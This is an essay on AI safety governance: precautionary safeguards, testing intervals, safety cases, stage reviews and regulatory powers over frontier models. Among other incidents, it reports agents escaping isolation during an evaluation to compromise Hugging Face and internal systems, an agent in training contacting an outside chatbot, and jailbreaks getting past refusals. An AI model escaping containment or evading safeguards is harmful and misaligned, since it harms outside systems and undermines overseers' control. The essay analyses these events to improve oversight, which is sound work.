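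Better evidence is useful only if it could change the decision. Suppose a company thinks, before testing, that a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and its test wrongly flags 10% of safe models. If the test catches 80% of dangerous models, a model that passes has a 2.4% chance of being dangerous, which is low enough for the company to release it without safeguards. If the test catches only half of them, a model that passes still has a 5.8% chance, which is too high, so the company should add safeguards whatever the result. An elicitation gap can therefore make a test useless for the decision even when the test detects many dangerous models.

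Safeguards can also fail. If they prevent only a share e of the loss, they are worth their cost when p exceeds C / (e × L), so half-effective safeguards are worth it only above a 10% probability of danger, instead of 5%. Taken literally, the formula implies that a company with very poor safeguards should not use them, but only because it leaves out the option of holding the model back. If holding it back would cost $300 million, a company with half-effective safeguards should release the model without them when the probability of danger is below 10%, release it with them between 10% and 50%, and hold it back above 50%.

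The share e is hard to estimate. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's tests of cyber jailbreaks, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker can rephrase a refused request, so refusing 91.5% of requests does not prevent 91.5% of the harm. If ten attempts were independent, at least one would get through about 59% of the time. The true chance could be much lower, because attempts aren't fully independent and OpenAI also has filters and account monitoring behind the model's refusals.

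A company should act at a lower probability of danger when the loss can't be reversed. Suppose the $50 million pays for five years of safeguards at $10 million a year, and a year of further study will settle whether the model is dangerous. A company that starts with safeguards can drop them after a year if the model turns out to be safe. A company that starts without them but runs the model on its own servers can add them after a year, so it risks only the first year's share of the loss, $200 million. Starting with safeguards is then worth the money if the probability that the model is dangerous is above 10/200, the same 5% as before.

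If the company instead lets anyone download the model, it can't add safeguards later and could lose the whole $1 billion. Spending $10 million now protects it against a net loss of $960 million (the $1 billion minus the $40 million it would then spend on safeguards for a dangerous model). The $10 million is therefore worth spending if the probability that the model is dangerous is above about 1%.

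The formula also assumes that whoever pays for the precaution (C) would suffer the loss (L). If a precaution costs $50 million and would prevent a $1 billion loss, society would want the developer to take it when the probability of the loss is above 5%. But a developer that would bear only a tenth of the damage would save itself only $100 million, so on purely commercial grounds it would act only above 50%.

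### The precautionary decisions of 2025 and 2026

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under its AI Safety Level 3 Standard, which requires stricter protections than the Level 2 baseline for all its earlier models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) reports that the company tested several versions of the model saved during training, including some without safety training, and judged the model by the best score any version achieved. Opus 4 did substantially better than its predecessor on tasks about acquiring viruses, and several outside testers reported that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested. Anthropic had still not determined that Opus 4 crossed the threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but said it could not clearly rule this out.

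Anthropic added classifiers, separate programs that read users' requests and the model's answers in real time and block a narrow class of dangerous information about such weapons. It also introduced more than 100 security controls against theft of the model, including limits on how fast data can leave its systems, since a model's files are very large. When the company reran its biology prompts with the new safeguards, they blocked every harmful response. The safeguards required a moderate amount of extra computation and also blocked some requests from legitimate users. Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the protections if it later concluded Opus 4 was below the threshold.

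OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 for ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and operates a computer on a user's behalf. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) rates the agent High for biological and chemical risk, while acknowledging that OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It also describes test results as a lower bound on what the model might do. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* notes that the agent appeared riskier than earlier models on certain tests. The rating activated safeguards that OpenAI had begun preparing in June, when it saw its models approaching the threshold. *Risky Business*, an analysis by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praises the company for acting without proof.

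In February 2026 OpenAI treated a model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High in cyber for the first time, again as a precaution. The evidence was mixed. OpenAI's models had improved quickly on the company's hacking exercises, but GPT-5.3-Codex never took over the AI Security Institute's simulated network. OpenAI says its protections against cyber misuse combine refusals by the model, classifiers around it, and later detection and disruption of abuse, and that it has strengthened them with each launch since February.

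On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical threshold. It based this on expert judgment and preliminary tests from the previous few days. Twenty-five days later, on 1 September, it had stronger evidence and formally rated Astra Critical. Astra had scored 100% on a benchmark in which models write attacks for known vulnerabilities. Because Astra might have seen those vulnerabilities in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 more recent ones, during which Astra found and used two unreported flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a hardened browser to run commands on the computer, and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

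The published evidence covers only two important targets, a browser and an operating system, while the threshold refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI therefore used judgment in the final rating as well as in the provisional one.

The provisional rating affected Astra much earlier in its development than the 2025 ratings had affected other models. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before deployment for High models, and also during development for Critical models. In August the company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, and monitored every use of the model with tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that such monitoring takes roughly 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored. A company that spent $250 million a year on that inference would pay $50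 million for the monitoring, the same as C in the example. OpenAI also paused one kind of training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, although it attributes these delays partly to the Hugging Face incident.

That incident shows the risk of the opposite approach. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as advising people to "expect the unexpected" from AI. OpenAI's monitoring had depended on someone first recognising the danger.

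### Whether "cannot rule out" will fit every model

Critics of these decisions can object that no test can prove the absence of danger, so developers will soon be unable to rule it out for any model. The label would then apply to every model, and regulators could not use it to distinguish between them.

Anthropic and OpenAI have so far distinguished between models. Anthropic released the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 under the old baseline on the same day it gave Opus 4 the stricter protections, because it had concluded that Sonnet 4 was still below the threshold. It also ruled out that Opus 4 needed the level of protection above the one it received. OpenAI assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High and not Critical shortly before it reached the opposite conclusion about Astra.

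But within one area of risk, later models tend to get the same label. A few weeks after ChatGPT agent, OpenAI gave the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same High rating in biology, and Anthropic still applied its biological precautions to Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview a year later. The cost-loss example shows why. A test clears a new model if passing it brings the probability that the model is dangerous below 5%. A test that catches 80% of dangerous models can do this only if the probability was below 19% beforehand, and a test that catches half of them only if it was below 9%. As models improve, testers start from a higher probability of danger, so a new model can pass the test that cleared the previous generation and still not be cleared.

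The objection is therefore right about any fixed set of tests. But that isn't a reason for developers to drop the safeguards, because if every leading model might be dangerous, all of them may need safeguards. The regulator does lose a way to decide which of those models to examine first.

Developers could keep the label informative by stating before testing which result would rule out the danger. If no result could, the developer has already decided to add safeguards and should say so instead of presenting the decision as a test finding.

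Another remedy is to add higher thresholds, since OpenAI's framework defines none above Critical. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026) proposes a series of capability thresholds and would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. It suggests measuring progress mainly by perplexity, which indicates how uncertain a model is when it predicts text and falls as models improve. Regulators could still use perplexity to track progress after models had solved all the available hacking exercises. But perplexity, like training compute, is a proxy for general ability, and two models with the same score could differ greatly in how much they help an attacker.

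### Safety cases and the burden of proof

A rule-out rule specifies who has to produce the proof but not what it should look like. Engineers in other industries use a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to AI developers, who should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

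The developer starts with the claim it wants to establish, such as "releasing this model to the public is acceptably safe". It divides the claim into smaller ones until it can support each with evidence. For a weak model, the developer may only need to argue that the model can't do anything seriously harmful. OpenAI could no longer argue that for Astra, so it argued that its safeguards were sufficient. It named two ways the model could cause severe cyber harm, through malicious users or its own unauthorised actions, and gave evidence about its protections against each. OpenAI didn't present this as a safety case, but the argument has the same structure.

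Under an ordinary testing protocol, a model moves to the next stage unless evaluators find a problem. When a safety case is required, the model moves on only after the developer has argued that it is safe enough and a reviewer has accepted the argument. Missing evidence therefore delays the developer rather than putting the public at risk.

OpenAI moved towards this approach in autumn 2026. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because AI models become complex in new ways at each level of capability. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines cover only this kind of training, not the use of finished models. By 18 November, according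 to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could advance from research to internal use, or from internal use to customers.

A safety case can be well formed and still omit an ability that nobody knows about. Suppose a developer argues like this:

1. The model could cause serious harm by breaking into networks, by writing malicious software or by helping with fraud.
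2. Tests and safeguards have made each of these risks acceptably small.
3. So releasing the model is acceptably safe.

Even if all the evidence for the second premise is sound, the conclusion also requires the list in the first premise to be complete. If the model can talk employees into revealing their passwords and nobody thought to test for that, the argument fails at a point where the developer offered no evidence. Such gaps are likely. Ziosi and colleagues find that methods for anticipating misuse remain immature, partly because a frontier model's abilities depend on its prompts and tools, and that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

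A developer can respond by separately claiming that it has identified all of the system's harmful abilities, and supporting that claim with evidence. For instance, it can pay outsiders to look for anything harmful, without giving them a list, and cite their findings. This makes an unknown ability less likely to be missed, but a search can't show that it has found everything.

The developer can also rely on protections that work even if no one has identified the ability. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, so a model in training can't attack an outside company over the internet, even if testers don't know it has the ability to do so. But the unknown ability might be a way to escape this isolation. OpenAI looks for escape routes by having teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet. This tests the isolation against the models it already has and is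 less informative about the one it is about to train. The protection also ends with release, because customers want a model that can use the internet.

Unknown abilities are an even bigger problem for the show-danger rule, since nobody can show a danger they haven't thought of. But the objection does mean that an accepted safety case is weaker evidence for a model with many new abilities than for a slightly improved version of an old one.

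### Slower adoption while harms are being learned

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman examined a similar decision for a whole economy in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). In their model, each sector can keep an old technology or adopt a new one whose productivity grows faster. The new technology may be harmful. If it is, a disaster occurs at an unknown date, the damage is proportional to the technology's productivity, and some sectors that have adopted it can't switch back. As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that the technology is safe.

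An invented example shows how this leads to gradual adoption. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the technology is harmful and, if it is, a 30% chance each year that the harm appears. The probability that it is harmful falls to 14.9% after one year with no sign of harm, 7.9% after three, and 4.0% after five. Suppose each sector uses the cost-loss rule to decide how long to wait. A sector where little can go wrong, and which should therefore hold off only while the probability is above 15%, adopts the technology after one year. Sectors with limits of 10% and 5% adopt it after three and five years, respectively.

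Acemoglu and Lensman also find that if the damage is large enough, faster growth in the technology's productivity is a reason to adopt it more slowly. Faster growth makes adoption more profitable, but it also increases the damage that a locked-in sector would suffer. Private firms adopt too early because they don't bear all the damage. A rule that treats all sectors alike helps, but generally can't produce the best rate of adoption, because sectors differ in how much harm they risk.

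The case for waiting assumes that people learn about the harm as time passes, however little they use the technology. This assumption fits AI only partly, because much of the evidence about AI comes from use. In the invented example, if harm could appear only through use and nobody adopted the technology, the probability would still be 20% after five years. A small, closely monitored release is then better than waiting, because it produces evidence while limiting the damage. OpenAI's decision to give Astra's advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers before expanding access follows this logic.

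The model also has a single planner, who can slow adoption without falling behind a competitor. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026. In its November proposal, it says the pause came at a real competitive cost and that it didn't know whether other developers were following comparable standards. For a company in that position, C in the cost-loss rule includes the customers it may lose to a less cautious rival.

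The assumption that the technology is either harmful or safe from the start fits AI worst. Five years without incident would be good evidence about a single model. But developers release new models every few months and change the tools available to existing ones, so some of people's confidence is based on systems they no longer use.

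## When to test again

A test result applies to one model, with one set of tools, at one moment, and developers keep changing both the models and the tools. A protocol therefore needs rules for when to test again. Under the invented protocol, testers repeat their count every six months and whenever the company adds a tool or trains the model further. But the protocol does not require them to test a model before it is finished, before employees start using it, or after an accident.

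### Five kinds of trigger

The people who write protocols lack knowledge before training, at testing and after release. No single trigger makes up for all of this.

| Trigger | Ignorance it addresses | Ignorance it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed calendar | After release: testers find added abilities, up to one interval late | Before training: a new model can arrive between two dates |
| Growth in training compute | Before training: testers see new abilities while the model is still learning | After release: new tools and longer runs add no training compute |
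| A new stage (training, internal use, release) | Before training, and partly at testing, because each stage brings more realistic work | After release: the model has no further stage to enter |
| A change in tools or access | After release: testers examine the system as users will have it | At testing: an old test may not show what the new tool makes possible |
| An incident | At testing: investigators learn what the tests missed | Any danger that has not yet caused an incident |

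Scheduled tests happen without anyone having to notice a reason for them. Every other trigger depends on somebody recognising that a change is large enough, or an event serious enough, to require a test. The drawback of a schedule is delay. With tests every six months, a change that arrives at a random time waits three months on average, and at most six, before anyone examines it.

Compute growth is easy to measure, but OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) notes that models sometimes improve without major new training runs.

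A trigger based on tools works only for changes that the developer can see. The developer knows when it ships a new feature, but not when a customer connects the model to the customer's own software. The version used as the baseline also matters. Suppose a rule requires retesting when an update makes the model at least 1.5 times as successful at some task. Five updates that each improve it by a factor of 1.2 make the model about 2.5 times as successful, but they never trigger a test if the developer compares each version with the one before. Comparing each version with the last fully tested one would catch this cumulative improvement.

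A rule that requires retesting after an incident needs to define "incident". California has sued OpenAI over the breach of Hugging Face, and the state's attorney general called the breach one of 80 events that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. That number is an allegation, but if a company did have dozens of such events, retesting after every one would soon become a formality, and retesting only after events with outside victims would miss most of the warnings.

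### What the rules require now

Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice accept the most detailed duties. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) requires a full risk assessment before a model's release and lighter tests at trigger points throughout the model's life. Developers can define these points by time, training compute, stage of development, inference compute, or who may use the model and with which tools. They must also update their assessment if they have reason to think its conclusion no longer holds, for instance after further training or a serious incident. For their most capable models on the market, they must send the EU's AI Office an updated report at least every six months, with exceptions, such as for models that have not changed.

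General reviews must be no more than 12 months apart, according to *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm BCLP. A review must happen sooner if there is doubt that a developer's safety framework is adequate or that the developer is following it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says developers must also keep monitoring a model after release and track incidents.

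The Code covers all five kinds of trigger, but it lets the developer choose most of the numbers. A developer could choose a compute step so large that no test falls within a training run, and the AI Office would then have to argue that the choice was inappropriate.

Company frameworks are less specific. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, written with EU and Californian law in mind, says only that risk assessment "may" take place during development and after deployment. Anthropic's scaling policy of February 2026 calls for a risk report every three to six months. Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below each of its critical capability levels to catch models that it does not yet consider dangerous but that might become so before the next round of tests. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks but, in Google DeepMind's judgment, not the critical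 level.

Earlier frameworks contained firmer numbers. Anthropic's first scaling policy, from 2023, required a test after every fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) and every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools. A year later the company extended the three-month interval to six months. Google DeepMind's first framework aimed for a test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress.

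A compute trigger for retesting can be converted into a time interval. If the compute used in the largest training runs grows by a factor of 4.5 each year and algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute grows by a factor of 13.5 each year. It then quadruples in ln 4 / ln 13.5 years, or about 6.4 months. At these rates, Anthropic's fourfold compute trigger and its later six-month limit allowed about the same gap between tests.

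### The longest safe interval

Whether testing every six months is often enough depends on how fast models improve, how early the alarm is triggered and how long the developer takes to respond. Suppose the relevant ability doubles every D months and becomes dangerous at level L. The protocol's alarm threshold is L / B, which is a quarter of the dangerous level if B = 4, and the gap between L / B and L is the safety buffer. Testers repeat the test every T months, and the developer needs R months after an alarm to put safeguards in place.

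The worst case is a model just below the alarm level on the day of a test. Nobody acts, and the next test comes T months later. That test raises the alarm, but the safeguards take another R months. By then the ability has grown by a factor of 2^((T + R) / D). To stay at or below the dangerous level, that factor must be no more than B, which gives

T + R ≤ D × log2(B).

With B = 4, log2(B) is 2, so the interval and the response together can take up to two doubling times.

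METR's measurements of the length of tasks that models can complete give three values for D. The doubling time was about seven months from 2019 to 2025, but 89 days for models since 2024 in METR's January 2026 figures. Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down* reports roughly four months. The table assumes a response time of three months.

| Doubling time | Longest interval if B = 4 | B needed for half-yearly tests | B needed for yearly tests |
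|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 11 months | 2.4 | 4.4 |
| 4 months | 5 months | 4.8 | 13 |
| 89 days | about 3 months | 8.4 | 35 |

Testing every six months is therefore frequent enough at the old pace but not at either of the newer ones. Testing once a year is too infrequent at all three.

Suppose a model becomes dangerous once it can handle tasks that take a person 40 hours, and a test raises the alarm at 10 hours. In January, a model scores just under 10 hours and passes. If the length of task that models can handle doubles every four months, developers' best models reach 28 hours by July, when the next test raises the alarm. They reach 40 hours in September, but the safeguards aren't in place until October.

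The company in this example could respond faster instead of testing more often. If safeguards took one month instead of three, the longest interval at a four-month doubling time would be seven months, so testing every six months would be enough. With a doubling time of 89 days and an alarm at half the dangerous level, the ability goes from the alarm level to the dangerous level in just under three months, so a developer that needs three months to respond is too late even if it tests every day. This is a good reason to prepare safeguards before an alarm, as OpenAI did in the summer of 2025.

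A larger buffer allows longer intervals between tests but causes more false alarms. With yearly tests and an 89-day doubling time, the alarm for a danger that arises at 40-hour tasks would have to be set at about 70 minutes. Claude was completing twelve-hour tasks by April 2026, so a 70-minute alarm would not have distinguished recent models from one another. An early alarm should therefore usually lead to closer testing and preparation, as at Google DeepMind, rather than immediate restrictions on customers.

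Errors in the test also use up the buffer. If a small token budget makes a model look a quarter as capable as it is, a fourfold buffer is already gone when the period until the next test begins.

The formula works only for abilities measured on a scale where doubling is meaningful, such as task length. It doesn't work for success rates, because a rate of 60% can't double. Nobody knows L for most dangers, so a developer that claims a fourfold buffer is guessing where the danger begins. The formula can still show that a testing schedule is too slow under the developer's own assumptions.

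### When ability comes in jumps

The derivation assumes that ability grows a little every day, but a finished model doesn't improve until somebody changes it or its equipment. The best available ability therefore rises in steps, as new models or features arrive, and some steps are large. On OpenAI's hacking exercises, scores rose from 27% to 76% between two models released three months apart. Measured in odds, that is more than an eightfold rise, from 0.37 to 3.2, so a fourfold buffer on that scale would not have lasted until the second model. Claude Opus 4.6 never took over the AI Security Institute's simulated network, but Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced about two months later, did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

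If a new model can be J times as capable as the last one tested, it may be dangerous from its first day whenever J is larger than B. Requiring a test before anyone uses the new model helps, because the developer can hold the model back while it prepares safeguards. A slow response then delays the release but does not expose anyone else to the danger. Testing every month instead of every six months doesn't help, since the whole rise in capability happens between one model and the next.

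The doubling time can also change. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that AI had advanced drastically fast since roughly the summer. Figures reported by Outlook Business also suggest a doubling time somewhat shorter than four months. Claude could handle tasks of about 4 minutes in March 2024 and twelve hours in April 2026, which is about seven and a half doublings in 25 months, or one every 3.3 months. At that rate, the longest interval between tests, given a fourfold buffer and a three-month response, falls from 5 months to 3.7. A company that sets its schedule once, using last year's trend, may be testing too rarely by the time the schedule takes effect.

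The smooth trend is still useful for planning because the average pace has been steadier than the individual steps. A testing schedule should at least pass the formula, since one that is too slow for smooth growth is very unlikely to keep up with jumps. Even a schedule that passes may be too slow if one model is unusually good.

### The Hugging Face incident

Most of the legal and company thresholds apply to models nearing release, but in July 2026, models that OpenAI was still testing caused harm. During an internal evaluation of hacking ability, agents got past controls meant to keep them off the internet and compromised Hugging Face systems and part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". The model mainly responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表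 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

A duty to test before release would never have applied to that model. Testing every six months would have helped only if a test had fallen before July, and the accident happened during a test anyway. So a protocol needs to trigger an assessment before dangerous testing begins. Testers could run a short assessment in a more restricted environment to decide how much isolation and monitoring the full evaluation requires.

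OpenAI also learned that month that its tests before release had missed failures in another model, one that it had trained for long tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited use by employees revealed the failures. This new stage of use served as a further test. In response, OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions and then restored limited access.

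After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI stopped research in which frontier models could run code or use tools that could reach the internet, and assessed each workload before resuming it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company then monitored all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involved tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. After Astra's provisional Critical rating in August, OpenAI extended this monitoring to the rest of that model's tool use.

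### Reviews at each stage

The safety reviews that OpenAI had introduced by November 2026 cover both the model and its protections, and they separate three stages.

| Stage | How people use the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers train, test and use it in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Employees use it for ordinary work outside those environments | The model's own good behaviour, filters and monitoring |
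| External deployment | The public and other organisations use it | The model's own good behaviour, filters and investigation of misuse afterwards |

OpenAI relies on isolation early because it can't yet count on a model in training to behave as intended. Moving to internal use is a large step because it gives the model access to the internet and to the company's Slack messages, source code and parts of its infrastructure. Before then, testers check for particular failures, such as getting around security restrictions. They also replay records of real programming work to see how the model tends to act, and assess how easily monitors can detect misbehaviour from the model's reasoning and actions.

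Before public release, OpenAI runs more safety evaluations and automated attacks on the safeguards. Outside testers also examine the most capable models. Staff review the alerts that monitors raised during months of internal use and look for changes in the underlying behaviour. This review becomes part of the evidence for release.

These reviews address the main weakness of release-only testing, but the Hugging Face agents were still in the research stage, before the first review. At that stage, isolation, monitoring and a fast response protect outsiders. On 20 September an agent in a training run contacted an outside chatbot from an environment that was meant to be cut off from the internet. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI stopped the work only after two and a half hours. Under a target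 OpenAI set in August for likely breaches of critical security boundaries, staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. If this alert belonged in that class, the response missed the target by a wide margin.

The pause in training and evaluation that followed lasted until 1 October. OpenAI now has a central control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Almost all of the remaining response time is spent on people deciding.

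Stage reviews also leave gaps within a stage. A released model can gain tools and longer running times for a year without entering a new stage. In the invented case, the June feature came after release, so only the trigger for new tools applied. Training runs can also be long, and the safety documentation OpenAI proposed in September would add a checkpoint within the research stage.

### Waiting before a model helps build its successor

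A model can have large effects inside a company without taking any harmful action, by speeding up research on the next model. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems build more capable versions of themselves. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, METR found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Amodei says AI can't yet build its successors without people, but may be able to soon.

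One of the five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) is a speed limit on using AI models to develop more capable ones. As a first step, Anthropic adopted a 14-day waiting period after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During that period, the company will not use the model for research aimed at improving the capabilities of future models, though safety work is exempt. According to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an account from the partisan news site Freedom Bunker, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend.

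The wait does little to slow today's research, because researchers can keep using the previous model. Suppose the old model makes research 1.8 times as fast as unaided work and the new one makes it twice as fast. By using the old model for 14 days, the company loses 14 × (1 − 1.8/2), or 1.4 days of progress at the new pace. Over 90 days, it would lose only nine. If the new model instead made research three times as fast as the old one does, the company would lose 60 days of progress over a 90-day wait. The wait therefore slows research more as the leaps between models grow, which fits Amodei's comparison with a control rod in a reactor.

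The wait also limits how quickly a chain of models can form, with each model building the next. The middle column below gives the most steps such a chain could take in a year if building a model took no time. The last column gives the chance that people would see at least one example of a failure that occurs at random, on average once every 30 days of monitored use.

| Waiting period | Most steps a year | Chance of seeing the failure |
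|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 26 | 37% |
| 60 days | 6 | 86% |
| 90 days | 4 | 95% |

Two weeks is enough for many capability tests. Fifty-nine attempts on a simulated network can run at the same time, and a company could also run ten times as many copies of the model in ordinary work, which would raise the 37% to 99%. But extra copies don't reveal a failure that appears only after one copy has worked for a month, and they don't help people think faster. When OpenAI suspected in August that Astra had critical abilities, it needed 25 days and a newly built test to reach a firm conclusion. A 14-day wait would have ended before OpenAI reached that conclusion, while a 60-day wait would have left five weeks to act on it.

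The published 14-day commitment also allows the model's use in research once the wait ends, whatever anyone finds, whereas a model can fail a stage review. Amodei's proposal would let the agency extend the wait, which would give a bad finding some consequence. Anthropic counts the 14 days from the end of training, which leaves open whether an unfinished version may contribute to research before then. Someone also has to decide which models "advance the frontier" and which research counts as safety work.

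Some critics think the period is far too short. Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, makes the optimistic assumption that self-improvement would take six more generations of Claude to become truly dangerous. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days. Amodei's legal proposal would raise the total to between 360 and 540 days, which is still short if the safety problems take many years to solve. Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks they will take that long. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, he calls for an early pause in AI research while governments negotiate an international slowdown, because America's lead over China is much shorter than the time needed to solve these problems.

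The start-up founder Brivael Le Pogam objects from the other side. According to Freedom Bunker, he thinks the regulator would become the plan's single point of failure, and that rules only large developers can afford to follow would protect them from competition. A fixed period with no extensions would give the regulator less power to abuse, but it would end on schedule even if testers had just found something alarming.

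Competition makes it hard for a developer to lengthen any voluntary wait. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Amodei describes even Anthropic's separate six-week delay in starting its next model as very substantial in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic used that delay to move staff to security and to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It says it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January, but its 14-day wait has no such condition.

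## Who sets the threshold, who measures and who can stop a model

Different people can hold the powers to set the threshold, run the tests, judge whether the results cross the threshold, and order a restriction. The invented protocol keeps all four powers inside the company, which picked the threshold of 20, employs the testers and appoints the safety committee. Similarly, Anthropic can extend, shorten or abandon its waiting period without asking anyone.

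Testing and judging are easy to confuse. In testing, Mythos Preview achieved 3 takeovers in 10 attempts, but someone still has to judge whether that result puts it over OpenAI's High threshold.

### Four powers under four sets of rules

| Power | OpenAI's own framework | EU AI Act | Illinois's audit law | US federal position, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the threshold | The company | Lawmakers set the compute threshold; developers define unacceptable risk | Lawmakers set the compute and revenue thresholds; developers define dangerous capabilities | A group led by the National Security Agency, which has published nothing |
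| Running the tests | The company, with some outside testers | The developer; the AI Office can run its own | The developer | The developer, and agencies to which it grants access |
| Judging the result | The company's staff and advisers | The developer, then the AI Office | The developer; an outside auditor checks its compliance | Officials, without published criteria |
| Ordering a restriction | The company | The European Commission | The developer; the state relies on penalties | No general power, but the Commerce Department has used export controls |

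OpenAI holds all four powers over its own models. Its Safety Advisory Group "may" review a decision, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee it. That committee is somewhat independent of the business, but the wording does not specify which decisions it sees.

The European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has the widest formal powers in the table. Article 92 of the AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and demand access to the model, including its source code. Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But developers run the routine tests and define unacceptable risk themselves, so the AI Office mostly checks models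 against thresholds the developers chose.

Unlike California, Illinois requires an independent audit. A compliance audit checks whether a company followed its published framework. If the framework allows the release of a model that breaks into 40 of the 50 simulated networks, the company can release that model and still pass the audit.

The FRONTIER Act, the House bill of July 2026 that would displace parts of the state laws, distinguishes compliance from adequacy. According to Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, large developers would need a yearly audit of whether they followed their frameworks. Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a licensed verifier to judge whether the framework, if followed, keeps catastrophic risk acceptably low.

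The federal government has so far relied on voluntary cooperation. In June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks developers to give the government access to their strongest models for up to 30 days before wider release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes that the order expressly authorises no mandatory licensing. Semafor's *View* reports that the White House doesn't plan to publish the review framework. In September, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and NVIDIA signed an accord with Trump that relies largely on voluntary measures, such as safety assessments by internal and external auditors. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) says Trump has encouraged the industry's "self-policing".

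Other governments are still assigning these powers. Britain's AI Security Institute runs some of the best public tests, but *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists statutory access to models and the power to stop them among the gaps in British law. Australia plans to separate measurement from enforcement, with its AI Safety Institute providing the technical expertise and a new regulator enforcing the rules, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). The government has not yet said which models the rules would cover.

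### Nineteen days without Fable 5

The federal government showed in June 2026 that it could stop a model without a law written for the purpose. Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, to a limited group. On 12 June, it received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordering it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, according to the Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release*.

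The order relied on export controls, which can also apply inside the United States. Giving a foreign national in the country access to controlled technology can count as a "deemed export". Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell users' nationalities in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

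The letter cited national security but, according to Anthropic, gave no details. The company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon, which had access to the model, had alerted the government. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, said the White House had first asked Amodei to fix or withdraw Fable 5, and that Amodei had declined.

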